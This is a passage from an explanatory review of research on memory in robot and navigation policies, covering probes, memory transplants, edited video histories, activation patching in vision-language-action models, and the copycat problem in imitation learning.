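Resampling the dynamics leaves the policy with a memory of an environment that no longer exists. This caused more failures than having no memory, and the researchers suggest that the policy was still making movements suited to the old environment. If so, the contents of its memory affected its movements. But a cube that suddenly changes its properties in mid-grip may also be easier to drop, whatever the policy remembers.

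The broken-joint test shows that the policy could adapt to a fault in the hand itself, which the probes had not covered. Hands whose joint broke partway through never performed quite as well as hands whose joint had been broken from the start. Akkaya and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The memory may have encoded the joint as working and become slow to change, or the policy may have had fewer flips in which to learn about the fault.

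### A navigator that could not see or feel walls

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. They sensed only their own position and heading, with no vision or collision sensor. They reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never visited.

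The researchers also scored each path's efficiency as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, with zero for a failed run. The agents averaged 62.9%. A hand-written rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets scored 46%, even though the researchers supplied the direction to turn at each wall.

Wijmans and colleagues tested how far back the agents' memory mattered by rebuilding it at each step from only the most recent observations. With just the latest observation, the agents almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel. Unlike a probe, this test changes the information available to the agent. The exact figure is uncertain because the agents had not trained with a shortened memory. Agents that had trained that way performed better, but even with 256 steps, the longest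 limit tested, they did not match agents with unlimited memory.

An agent can infer a collision when it tries to move forward and its position barely changes. A linear probe detected collisions from the memory state with 98% accuracy, and ten of the memory's 3,072 neurons were enough for 96%. The reported baseline is 50%, for random guessing. That baseline is lenient if collisions are rare, since always predicting "no collision" would score well above 50%.

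The agents spent most of their time near walls, and remembering collisions would help with that. But the probe does not show that they followed walls because of those ten neurons. Testing this would require changing the neurons' values while an agent is moving.

A different experiment shows why the agents needed to explore. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates learned nearly the shortest paths and did not follow walls. The layout was the same in every run, so it was no longer a hidden variable. This agent never reached the goal in a new house.

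### Maps drawn from memory

The researchers also trained a network to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory state, showing where it is possible to walk. They scored each plan by its overlap with the true one, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover together. The average score was 32.5%.

For comparison, the researchers moved an untrained agent along the same paths and drew plans from its memory. Those plans scored 12.5%. Both memories had received the same observations, so the difference came from what the trained agent had learned to store. However, some of the detail in the plans came from what the drawing network had learned about houses. When an agent had walked beside one wall, the network often drew a second, parallel wall, as in a corridor.

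An agent with a depth camera has less need to remember where the walls are. Floor plans decoded from such an agent's memory after training overlapped slightly less with the true layout than those from an untrained agent (40.1% against 42.9%), but they were more accurate on another measure.

### A second agent with the first one's memory

In one experiment, Wijmans and colleagues let an agent travel from a start to a goal, then copied its final memory state into a second agent at the start. The second agent had the same design and sensors, and had trained with memories of this kind. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent.

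Two controls show how much of this gain came from the contents of the memory. In one, the second agent started with a memory of all zeros. In the other, it received the memory of an untrained agent that the researchers had moved along the same path. In both, it scored 13 points less than it did with a trained agent's memory. The other 9 points of the gain arose partly because the second agent only faced journeys that the first had completed.

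The transplanted memory was equally useful for getting back from the goal to the start. The second agent skipped many of the first agent's detours and sometimes crossed floor that the first had never visited. A decoder trained to recover the first agent's past positions also made larger errors on detours, so the memory seems to have kept the useful route better than the detours.

This experiment partly answers the objection to probes. The second agent navigates using the first agent's memory, so the information in it is good enough to navigate by. But the second agent had to learn to read that memory, much as a probe does, and received it only after the first agent had arrived. The experiment with shortened memories shows that the first agent relied on observations from hundreds of steps earlier, but neither experiment shows that it steered by a map.

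### The same place, different movements

Suppose a blind agent stands at the same spot in two runs, facing a goal 3 metres ahead. In one run it has already tried to go forward here and hit a wall, and in the other it has just arrived. Its sensors give the same position and heading both times. In the first run, an agent that remembers the collision can turn and follow the wall, while in the second it moves forward and hits it. The earlier collision explains the difference, because it affects the present action through the memory state. The wall cannot explain it, just as the tiger's location could not, because the wall is there in both runs.

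Two robot hands may hold cubes in the same position but differ in the hidden variable, cube size, with one cube slightly larger than the other. After several flips, the hands' memories differ in a way that lets a probe predict the size, and their next finger movements may differ too.

Akkaya and colleagues noticed something similar on the real robot. The robot seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, or after it had been stuck on one face for a while. They suspected that the memory did not yet contain information about how the cube moves, or had lost it, but they did not measure this.

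To show that the remembered size causes the difference, an investigator would have to change only the part of the memory that encodes size, then check whether the fingers move as they would for the other cube. Resetting the whole memory would not show this, because it changes more than the remembered size.

### Later tests on the policy itself

More recent studies have changed narrower parts of a policy's memory or input without training a second agent. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repeatedly solved the same maze while keeping their memory between attempts. Once an agent had found a good route, its memory state repeated the same loop of values on every attempt, and similar routes produced similar loops.

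The researchers identified the directions in the memory that varied most closely with the route. They then gave an agent the stored memory state for the best route, keeping only those directions and randomising everything else. The agent typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps, compared with 250 when it had to explore. When they randomised only those directions and kept the rest, the advantage disappeared. This is much stronger evidence than the transplant, because the same policy that had formed the memory also acted on it. However, the experiment isolates the memory of a route, not of a single variable such as the position of one wall.

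Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, tested a variable that is easy to overlook. A robot making tea may see the same sequence of images after one minute as after four, but it should lift out the infuser only when enough time has passed. Their policy receives the time between observations, Δ, and uses it to update each number in its memory:

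new value = e^(−Δ/τ) × old value + (1 − e^(−Δ/τ)) × target value

The network sets the target and the time constant τ, which determines how quickly the old value fades. With a target of 0 and a τ of 5 seconds, a value that starts at 1 falls to 0.30 after 6 seconds. If the policy's clock runs at double speed, the value falls to 0.09 in the same time.

In one simulated task, the robot sees a brief cue and must cross a passage 6 to 9 seconds later. A linear probe could read the time since the cue from the memory state with an average error of 0.04 seconds, compared with 0.83 seconds when using only the time since the start of the run. The researchers then changed the time intervals supplied to the policy, while the robot and the images ran at normal speed. Halving the intervals made the robot cross later and doubling them made it cross earlier, in all 50 pairs of trials for both versions of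 the policy.

The intervals can affect the action only through the memory, so the test is evidence that the policy uses the elapsed time the probe had found there. Two runs with identical images can therefore end in different actions because one lasted longer. An investigator comparing them would need the timestamps as well as the images.

### Hidden properties in learned embeddings

In *Learning and Understanding a Disentangled Feature Representation for Hidden Parameters*, Reale and Russell (2022) tried to make hidden properties easier to recover. They trained a network to predict what will happen after each action, using memory states taken from other moments in the same run. Only information that stays true throughout a run, such as the strength of gravity or the mass of a drone's payload, is useful at every moment, so the network learned to keep mainly that information in its memory.

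They also measured the distance between two memory states by how much the network's predictions changed when one replaced the other, averaged over many situations. Two states can be close by this measure even if their numbers are very different. Unlike an ordinary probe, the measure depends on how the network uses its memory, but it still concerns predictions rather than the choice of action.

*Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling* (Ko, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that plans by generating a video of what it should do. After a failed attempt, it uses the recording to choose a different plan. Linear probes could predict the hidden property from embeddings of these recordings. The table gives R² for continuous properties, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

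| Hidden property | Task | Probe's score before contact | Probe's score from the whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of mass | pushing a bar | R² = −0.002 | R² = 0.77 |
| Centre of mass | lifting a bar | R² = −0.002 | R² = 0.82 |
| Friction | sliding a brick | R² = −5.5 | R² = 0.84 |
| How the lid opens | opening a box | 65% correct | 100% correct |
| Direction of turning | turning a tap | 55% correct | 92.5% correct |

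The scores before contact are a valuable control because they show that the probe was not judging by the object's appearance. But the embeddings came from a general-purpose image network, so the probes mainly show that the property is visible in the recording, as when a bar tilts because it was lifted away from its centre of mass.

A separate test shows that the planner's assumption about the property matters. When Ko and colleagues gave the planner the true value, it succeeded on its first attempt in 88% to 100% of trials. On four tasks with real robots, using the recording of one failed attempt raised the success rate of the next attempt from 30.0% to 63.8%.

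### Beliefs or value gradients

The usual theory is that a recurrent network's memory approximates a belief. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) examines when a very simple memory could do this. A linear memory updates by mixing its old values in fixed proportions and adding a term for the new observation. Bayes' rule is generally more complicated, but logarithms simplify it. In the tiger problem, each "left" multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by about 5.7, which adds 1.73 to the logarithm of the odds. While the controller only listens, a memory that adds 1.73 for each "left" and subtracts 1.73 for each "right" tracks the belief exactly.

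Zhao and colleagues proved that when the hidden state changes in a fixed, predictable way, a linear memory can reproduce the logarithm of the belief, up to a constant that does not affect the probabilities. If the state departs from this pattern with a probability proportional to a small number ε, a linear memory can still identify the current state with an error rate that shrinks in proportion to ε log(1/ε), and no method can make the error shrink faster. These results show what a linear memory can represent, but a particular trained network may have learned something else.

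Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven argue in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) that a controller needs only part of the belief. When the state consists of continuous quantities such as positions and speeds, the best action depends on how the expected future cost would change if each quantity were slightly different. These sensitivities make up the value gradient. For a walking robot, one of them would be how much the expected cost rises if the robot leans slightly further forward. On this theory, two histories lead to different actions when they imply different sensitivities, even if the controller's best guess about the state is much the same after both.

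To test the theory, they trained controllers to calm a simulated nerve cell while observing only its voltage. They computed the true value gradients and tried to read them from the controllers' memory with a linear probe. A high score alone would prove little, because the value gradient depends on the state, and a memory that perfectly tracked only the state would score an R² of about 0.87.

Of six types of recurrent network trained only by reward, one clearly exceeded this level, four roughly matched it and one fell well below it. When Leeftink and colleagues added a training goal that pushed the memory towards the value gradient, five of the six exceeded this level. The added goal also raised the average reward of all three types of network they tested on two simulated walking robots. Value gradients therefore seem useful to store in memory, but there is little evidence that networks usually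 learn to store them when trained by reward alone.

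## Robots that act on video of their own past

Akkaya and colleagues could erase the robot hand's memory, but they couldn't change the remembered size of the cube without changing anything else. Some newer robots keep a record of their past as ordinary video, so an investigator can cut out one event, or paste in a different one, and see what the robot does next.

These robots run on vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA's two main parts are a backbone, which is a network already trained on large numbers of images and texts, and a smaller action head, or action expert, which outputs a short sequence of movements. Developers train both parts to imitate recorded demonstrations.

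Most VLAs act on a single image or on less than a second of video, which isn't enough when the same view can require different actions. In the Cover Blocks task, a robot puts identical lids over red, green and blue blocks, then has to uncover them in that order. Once the lids are on, every arrangement of the blocks looks the same. In another task, the robot must move an object a set number of times, and the scene may look the same after the second move as after the third.

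### From a minute of video to one sentence

Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleMemVLA*, describe a VLA with no separate memory. For most tasks, it processes up to a minute of past video again at every decision:

1. The backbone receives up to 120 time-stamped frames from the robot's main camera, the current images from its wrist cameras, and the instruction.
2. It writes one sentence describing the current sub-task, such as picking up the cube for the third time.
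3. The action head receives the backbone's internal numbers for the words of that sentence, plus the current positions of the robot's joints. It never receives the video.
4. The action head starts from random noise and refines it into a sequence of movements. The robot carries out the first part of the sequence, and the process repeats.

The past can therefore affect the movements only through the numbers attached to that sentence.

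In simulation, the model succeeded in 98 of 100 trials of Cover Blocks and in all 100 trials of a task that requires counting button presses. It averaged 88.3% on RoboMME, a set of 16 memory tasks with 50 trials each. On a real two-armed robot, it completed Cover Blocks in 35 of 60 trials and, in another task, returned a block to its original mat in 28 of 40. The real robot failed mainly through errors such as missed grasps, and it could still identify the right covers after missing one, so a failed trial is weak evidence that it had forgotten what happened earlier.

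### Editing the past while the present stays fixed

To test how the model uses its history, Yin and colleagues stopped at a chosen decision, edited the earlier video and ran the model again. They kept the model, the instruction, the current images and the joint positions unchanged.

| Task | Edit to the past video | Result | Comparison edit that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover Blocks | mask the moment when the robot covers the red block | chooses the wrong cover | mask irrelevant video |
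| Cover Blocks | insert video from another run, with the red block under a different cover | chooses the cover in the inserted video | insert video showing the same cover |
| Recalling a colour | replace a magenta cue with a red one | grasps the red block | mask irrelevant video |
| Moving an object a set number of times | mask one completed pick-and-place | count drops by one, for example from "the fourth time" to "the third time", and the robot makes an extra pick | mask a similar stretch with no pick-and-place |
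| Copying a demonstrated pattern | replace a demonstration that begins with a forward move by one that begins with a move to the right | moves right | insert another demonstration with the same first move |

Inserting video is a stronger test than masking it, because it lets researchers predict which cover the robot will choose. With the evidence masked, a robot that guessed among three covers would be wrong two times out of three, so a wrong choice shows only that the missing segment mattered. Inserting video is also half of the exchange in Miller's theorem, since one run receives the part of another run's past that differs from its own and should then act as that other run did.

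The comparison edits rule out the abrupt cut at each splice as the cause of the model's changed choice. These edits also created a cut, but the inserted video showed the red block going under the same cover as before, and the choice stayed the same.

The main weakness is that the paper presents these edits as individual cases, without saying how many the researchers tried or how often the edits worked. The cases show that the model can act on specific past events, but not how reliably it does so.

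Changes applied to whole trials support the same conclusion. In Cover Blocks, where the decisive event happened about 25 seconds earlier, the model succeeded with a 30-second window of video and failed with a 15-second one. Shuffling the frames made it fail at both Cover Blocks and the button task. Setting every time stamp to zero had no effect on Cover Blocks but roughly halved success at counting presses.

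### What the sentence leaves out

The action head receives more than the sub-task sentence. If one run produces "uncover the red block" and another "uncover the green block", the different sentences may therefore not fully explain the different movements.

For each word, it receives a combination of two lists of numbers, an embedding and a hidden state. The embedding is the same wherever that word occurs. The hidden state is what the backbone computes at that word after processing everything before it, including the video. Yin and colleagues tested the embeddings and hidden states separately on Cover Blocks and the button task. The robot mostly kept to its original target when they replaced the embeddings with those for a different target, but it switched to the new target when they replaced the hidden states instead. Setting the hidden states to zero made the robot fail.

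They also deleted the word that named the target, so the sentence was the same at every decision. The robot still uncovered the blocks in the right order and pressed the button the right number of times. Two runs can therefore produce the same sentence but different movements because their histories differ. A difference between two sentences is a useful clue, but identical sentences don't show that the two histories had the same effect.

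### Clearing, freezing and swapping a compressed memory

In *MemJev* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), all information about the past reaches the action policy as text. A high-level model has a fixed-size recurrent memory and access to the last eight sampled frames. It chooses a subgoal from a list and, if the subgoal involves an object, the object's position in the image. The separate action policy receives the instruction, the chosen subgoal and position as text, and the current observation, but no history. If all of these inputs match in two runs, the past cannot explain a difference in movement, which probably comes from random noise in the action policy.

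The subgoal doesn't explain why the high-level model chose it. To find out why, Park and colleagues edited the recurrent memory during 800 test episodes, 50 for each of the 16 RoboMME tasks. The tasks fall into four groups: counting events, keeping track of hidden objects, recalling which object or place an earlier event involved, and imitating a demonstrated movement. Many of the tasks begin with a video demonstration. The table gives success rates.

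| Memory | All tasks | Counting | Hidden objects | Recalling events | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 57.3% | 67.0% | 49.5% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| Only the last eight frames | 26.8% | 16.0% | 39.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Nothing stored after the robot starts acting | 39.5% | 13.0% | 42.0% | 57.0% | 46.0% |
| Demonstration not stored | 33.9% | 68.5% | 21.5% | 35.0% | 10.5% |
| Swapped with another episode's | 36.6% | 42.0% | 45.0% | 28.0% | 31.5% |

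The intact score averages three runs and each edited score comes from one run, but most of the differences are large. They show which part of the past each group of tasks depends on. Counting scores collapse when the memory omits the robot's own actions, and imitation scores collapse when it omits the demonstration. Neither group loses much from the other edit.

For the swap, the researchers replaced the memory before every decision with one from the corresponding point in a different episode of the same task. The lower score shows that the right contents matter, but not whether the robot went for the object that the other episode called for. The test with inserted video in SimpleMemVLA did show this.

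Yin and colleagues rebuilt their model with three kinds of limited memory, and a recurrent version scored only 20.6% on RoboMME. They argue that such memories do poorly because they must discard information before anyone knows what a later decision will need. But they trained the recurrent version on only four consecutive decisions at a time, and the intact MemJev, which also has a recurrent memory, scores 57.3% on the same tasks. Part of the low score probably comes from the training rather than from recurrence itself.

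A robot can also perform worse with a history than without one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RecastVLA*, store the past in the weights of a small network inside the action head. The robot updates these weights after generating each sequence of movements. They tested one trained model under four conditions on 50 simulated tasks from RoboTwin, a benchmark of general manipulation rather than memory, with the same starting scenes and random seeds in each condition.

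| Stored state | Success |
|---|---|
| Starts fresh and accumulates during the episode | 72.4% |
| Reset before every decision | 67.7% |
| Starts with the final state from a similar task | 74.6% |
| Starts with the final state from an unrelated task | 60.4% |

The researchers imported another task's state only once, before the first movement, and normal updates continued afterwards. Even so, a state from an unrelated task lowered success by 12 points compared with a fresh start, and by 7 points compared with constant resetting. Successful trials also took longer, using about 48% of the allowed time instead of 30%. A robot may therefore act differently in two identical scenes because of an earlier, unrelated task if its memory isn't reset in between.

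### Patching, step by step

Replacing SimpleMemVLA's hidden states and swapping MemJev's memory are both forms of patching. In its general form, patching takes a state from one run, the donor, and puts it into another, the recipient:

1. Choose two runs that differ in a known way, such as the colour of an earlier cue.
2. Run the donor and save its internal state at a chosen point in the network.
3. Run the recipient on its own inputs, but replace its state at that point with the saved one. Everything after that point computes as usual.
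4. Use the same random noise with and without the patch, so that noise cannot cause the difference.
5. Measure how far the recipient's behaviour has moved towards what the donor's information would predict.

For the last step, *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) compares three predicted paths of a robot's hand. The original path o comes from the unpatched recipient, the patched path p from the recipient with the donor's state, and the reference path r from asking for the other object in the recipient's scene:

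E = (p − o) · (r − o) / ‖r − o‖²

The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so E measures only movement in the direction of the reference. Suppose the hand would normally finish 10 centimetres to the left of centre and the reference path finishes 10 centimetres to the right. If the patched hand finishes 4 centimetres to the right, it has moved 14 of the 20 centimetres, so E calculated from the endpoint alone is 0.7. An E of 0 means the patch caused no movement towards the reference, and an E of 1 means it moved the path all the way.

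A high E doesn't show what kind of information the patch carried, so the study changes the donor to distinguish the possibilities. Suppose the recipient's scene has an apple on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. Each of the last three columns gives the side the hand should reach for if the patch transfers only that column's kind of information.

| Donor's scene | Donor's instruction | Which object to pick up | Where the objects are | Where to reach |
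|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana left, apple right | banana | right | right | left |
| apple left, banana right | banana | right | left | right |
| banana left, apple right | apple | left | right | right |

The experiment covered three VLAs and 13 pairs of objects. Patching the connections between the backbone and the action expert barely changed the hand's movement when the first donor in the table was used (E never exceeded 0.022 in magnitude), but changed it substantially with the other two donors. This is the pattern for where to reach. Patching the object's name early in the backbone gave the pattern for which object to pick up.

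The effect at the connections came mostly from a few neighbouring layers. In the model MolmoBot, patching one of the 36 connections moved the hand more than half of the way to the reference, and patching three adjacent ones moved it close to 70% of the way. A version trained with only those three connections succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated trials, compared with 46.9% for the original. This supports the patching result without relying on any patched state. However, all the patches were made at the first step of an episode, with both objects in view, so they don't test memory.

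Patching every layer separately requires many runs. Attribution patching needs fewer because it estimates each effect by multiplying the difference between the two states by the slope of the error with respect to that state. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compared these estimates with exact patching on two VLAs while changing the wording of instructions. The estimates matched closely for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, a widely used VLA, so estimates for π0.5 need checking against exact patching.

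### Patching a robot's memory

Na, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied patching to memory in *T4CT*. In their simulated task, a coloured cue appears and vanishes, then five cubes appear in shuffled positions, and the robot must reach for the one that matches the cue. They compared two policies built on π0.5 with the same type of memory. The baseline had ordinary VLA training, while the T4CT policy had an extra training goal.

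The researchers took 78 moments when the robot had to choose. At each one, they kept the current observation and noise fixed and replaced the memory with one from another episode, once for each of the other four colours. They generated 16 actions from each of the 312 swapped memories.

| Measurement | Baseline | T4CT |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the cue's colour from memory | at least 97% | at least 97% |
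| With its own memory, reaches for the cued cube | 39% | 96% |
| With a swapped memory, reaches for the cube that memory indicates | 16% | 95% |
| Changes cube when only the memory changes | 11% | 99% |
| Changes cube when only the noise changes | 56% | 1% |

Guessing would pick the cued cube 20% of the time. The baseline's memory held the right colour almost every time, but the colour had little influence on its choice. If the baseline reached for a red cube in one run and a blue one in another, the noise would be a more likely cause than a difference in remembered colour, even though a probe would probably find different colours in the two memories.

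On a real robot with four cubes, the researchers swapped in memories of three different colours and tested each with three draws of noise. T4CT reached for the cube of the colour in the swapped-in memory in all nine runs, and the baseline did so in two.

Na and colleagues traced the baseline's problem to its training. A VLA of this kind learns by recovering a demonstrated movement from a copy mixed with noise. Even when the mixture is half noise, the correct cube can be identified from it with 81% accuracy. Once the arm starts to move, the cube can also be identified from the current images and joint positions, with 97% accuracy after two frames. Memory is therefore useful only when the movement is just starting and the copy is mostly noise, so using it rarely helps during training. T4CT adds a small network that must predict the movement from the current observation and the memory, without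 the noisy copy. The action expert starts from this prediction and refines it.

### States the network would never produce

Patching relies on the altered network still working normally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that this can fail because the patched state may be one that the network never produces by itself. Suppose a network's states have two coordinates and always lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible, but copying the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin. The researchers found that three common methods of intervention all produced states that differed measurably from natural ones.

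An unusual patched state is harmless if later layers ignore the direction in which it is unusual, since the difference then has no effect on their output. But the patch can also activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. They constructed a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Natural A inputs activate one of two units, and a third unit stays inactive for every natural input. Adding the average difference between A and B to a B input changes the network's answer to A, as intended, but in one case only by activating the third unit. The patch then appears to confirm how the network recognises A, although no natural input uses that pathway.

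A patch may also appear to work in one context and fail in another. When Grant and colleagues added a context value to their network, the same patched state produced class A at low values. At some other values it produced a third class, C, where a natural input would not have.

They recommend reporting how far patched states depart from natural ones and testing patches in many contexts. They also adapted a training method to keep patched states close to natural ones. In a language model, it reduced the departure without making the intervention less accurate. They warn that smaller departures make hidden pathways less likely but cannot rule them out. Whether a departure matters also depends on the claim. A patch that reliably redirects the output may be good evidence that a state affects behaviour, but not of how it does so.

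The objection applies to the robot experiments to different degrees. Na and colleagues replaced the entire memory with one that the same policy had formed in another episode, so they did not mix parts of two memories. The cubes were also shuffled, so the colour in the replacement memory could plausibly have come before the arrangement the robot saw. In MemJev, the other episode may have had objects in different places, so some of the drop in success could come from a memory that doesn't fit the current view.

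RecastVLA is the model most likely to be affected by an unfamiliar state. It trained on only four observations at a time, always starting from a fresh state, so a state built up over a whole episode of a different task is far from anything in its training. The 12-point drop may be partly due to this unfamiliarity rather than to misleading information about the past.

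## Imitators that repeat their previous action

The baseline robot in Na and colleagues' experiment remembered the colour of its cue but hardly used it. Imitators can also fail in the opposite way, by relying on a part of the history that should not affect the action, often their own previous action. They may then act differently after two similar histories because of that irrelevant feature, rather than because of evidence, chance or a near-tie.

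### Why copying scores well

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. In a recording of a human driver, the action at every step is "brake" until the light turns green and "throttle" afterwards. A policy that copies the driver's previous action gets only one step wrong, the one where the driver sets off, so it would score 99% on a recording of 100 steps. On the road it would never set off, because its own previous action would always be "brake".

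Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's actions change little from step to step and the imitator can work out the previous action from its history. The history doesn't have to include past actions, since two successive camera frames show whether the car is moving. *Causal confusion* and *inertia* are other names for the same problem, according to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021).

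*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pedestrian who comes into view in front of a moving car. An expert brakes at once, but a copycat keeps driving and brakes late or not at all. If the same copycat had been standing still at that spot, it would have stayed there. It would see the same pedestrian in both runs and act differently only because of what it was doing a moment earlier.

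Tests on held-out recordings don't reveal the problem, because copying the previous action works well on them. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trained imitators to play Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen as a small number. In Pong, the number made the imitator better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings but worse at playing. They also cite an earlier driving simulation in which a policy that saw its own past positions predicted the expert better than one that didn't, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

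### The action-predictability test

To detect copying, Wen and colleagues measured how easily they could predict a policy's actions from its earlier ones. They trained imitators to control six simulated robots. Each imitator saw the robot's joint positions at the last two steps but not its velocities, so it had reason to use the history. The researchers then trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, without observations, once on the expert's runs and once on the imitator's.

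The imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's on all six robots. The error in predicting the expert's actions was about 3 times as large on a running robot called HalfCheetah, 8 times on a one-legged hopper, and nearly 40 times on a humanoid.

Imitators that were more predictable relative to their experts also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. With only six robots, this is weak evidence that copying the previous action caused the low rewards. Poor performance could also have made the imitators more predictable, since a robot that has fallen over or never started moving is easy to predict. Wen and colleagues saw some HalfCheetah robots that never started moving, and a two-legged walker that fell because it kept its right knee extended.

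The test also describes a whole policy, not a particular pair of runs. A copycat policy may still respond to some observations, and a policy that alternates between two actions is perfectly predictable from its past actions even though it never repeats the previous one.

### Two early remedies

Wen and colleagues' remedy is to train two networks against each other. The first summarises the observation history for the part of the policy that chooses actions. The second, an adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from that summary, while the first is trained to make the prediction fail. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove useful information, because the next action usually resembles it. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so the summary has to lose only the information about the previous action that the next action does not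 already provide.

This, together with a penalty on the amount of information in the summary, raised the walker's average reward from 592 to 1,296 and the hopper's from 293 to 1,086. The experts scored 2,428 on the walker and 1,780 on the hopper. Actions became less predictable on all six robots. These results are better evidence that copying had hurt performance, because the researchers changed how much the policy could copy. They reported no significant improvement for policies that used camera images.

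Chuang and colleagues designed a remedy for imitators that act from images. A separate memory network learns to predict the *change* from the previous action to the next one. This change is zero while a car holds a steady speed, so the network can't predict it by copying the previous action. The policy combines this memory with the current image.

The controller was tested in a driving simulator with dense traffic, on 25 routes in four kinds of weather. It completed 52 drives on average, compared with 34 for a plain imitator with the same history and 13 for one that saw only the current image. The plain imitator often repeated its previous action, but having the history still helped it more than it hurt.

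The researchers also edited the history directly. For moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going, they replaced every past frame with a copy of the current one, as if the car had been standing still. Nothing in the scene required the car to stop, but the plain imitator now stopped in 41% of cases and the improved one in 16%.

### Newer imitators do not always copy

These remedies assume that an imitator depends too much on its past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the predictability test and found that this was true of older policies, which output a single best estimate of the action. But the actions of diffusion policies, which generate movements by refining random noise, were less predictable from earlier actions than the expert's were. The remedy was to train the policy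 to reconstruct its past actions as well as predict future ones, the reverse of Wen and colleagues' approach. This tripled the average success rate of policies with long histories.

*Workspace Models* (2026) still lists copying the previous action among the risks of giving a robot a long history, but an investigator has to test whether a particular policy does it.

### Navigators that have left their route

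*MOON* (2026) studies a related failure in vision-and-language navigation, where a simulated robot follows written directions through a building using its camera. The robot can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 15 degrees or stop. The researchers ran four existing policies on the same 600 sets of directions and counted a robot as off its route when it was more than 2 metres away.

They then restarted each policy from the same position with the same directions and current image, but with different histories. When the robot was on the route, clearing the history reduced success from 76.0% to 48.3%. At 779 moments at least ten steps after the robot had left the route, clearing it raised success from 13.1% to 26.3%. The table shows how far success at these later moments fell below the level with a cleared history.

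| History given to the policy | Success lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Its own, complete | 13.2 |
| Its own, in shuffled order | 13.0 |
| A history from another scene | 12.5 |
| Its own, up to the moment it left the route | 10.0 |
| Copies of the current image | 8.7 |
| Noise | 7.7 |
| Its own, last two steps only | 3.5 |

The specific things the robot had seen explain little of the failure. Removing the images of the wrong rooms restored only about 3 points, but it should have restored most of the lost success if those images had misled the policies. A history from a different scene also did nearly as much harm as the robot's own.

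The policies used the content of the history when they were on the route. Shuffling the history there lowered their performance by 5 to 11 points, depending on the policy, and replacing it with history from another scene lowered it by 6 to 20. But after a wrong turn, most of the harm from the history remained whatever it showed.

*MOON* suggests that the mere presence and length of a history affect the policy, because in training a long history always came from an expert who was on course. The loss grows with longer histories, which fits this explanation. But noise and copies of the current image did noticeably less harm than real images from another scene. Part of the loss may therefore come from the general appearance of a journey in progress, even if the specific places shown don't contribute.

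The policies' mistakes were also examined at moments just after a forward step. The table shows how often the next few actions included no turn, both for the policies and for a program that knows the shortest path to the goal.

| Position | Shortest-path program | Own history | Shuffled history | History from another scene | Cleared history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the route | 31.0% | 49.5% | 50.4% | 51.3% | 20.4% |
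| Just after leaving it | 1.9% | 48.1% | 51.7% | 45.5% | 10.9% |
| At least ten steps later | 4.8% | 46.8% | 48.9% | 47.2% | 9.3% |

A robot that has left the route almost always needs to turn, but the policies given a history continued without turning about as often as before. *MOON* calls this *behavioural inertia*. The term covers more than copying the robot's last action, because a history that is shuffled or taken from another scene may end in a different action.

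Clearing the history made the policies turn more often everywhere. On the route, they turned more often than the shortest-path program did. Clearing may therefore help partly by making the policies turn more in general, which happens to be right when the robot is lost.

The four policies also differed in ways that their averages don't show. On the route, shuffling reduced one policy's rate of continuing without a turn from 77% to 52% and raised another's from 44% to 63%. Content therefore did affect individual policies' actions, although every policy still continued more often with a shuffled or swapped history than with a cleared one. The researchers judged success with a shuffled or swapped history to be equivalent to success with the full history, within 5 points overall and 8 for each policy, but they disclose that they chose these margins after seeing the results. They also counted a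 stop as continuing without a turn. Counting stops the other way lowers the table's 48.1% to 44.9% and its 46.8% to 41.8%.

Clearing the history also does not reliably make a particular run succeed. Clearing it at the moment the controller left the route turned 195 of 790 failures into successes, but it also turned 58 of 125 successes into failures. An investigator comparing a successful run with a failed one would have to clear the history in both to learn whether it caused the different outcomes.

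### Telling habit from inference

A controller often needs its past actions to move smoothly, as Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, so depending on them is not a fault in itself. It becomes a fault when the controller would act the same way even if the evidence changed.

One test changes the evidence but keeps the earlier actions the same, for example by adding a pedestrian in front of a moving car. A controller that responds to the evidence should brake, and a copycat should keep going. The two behave differently only when the expert changes its action, so those moments are the most informative.

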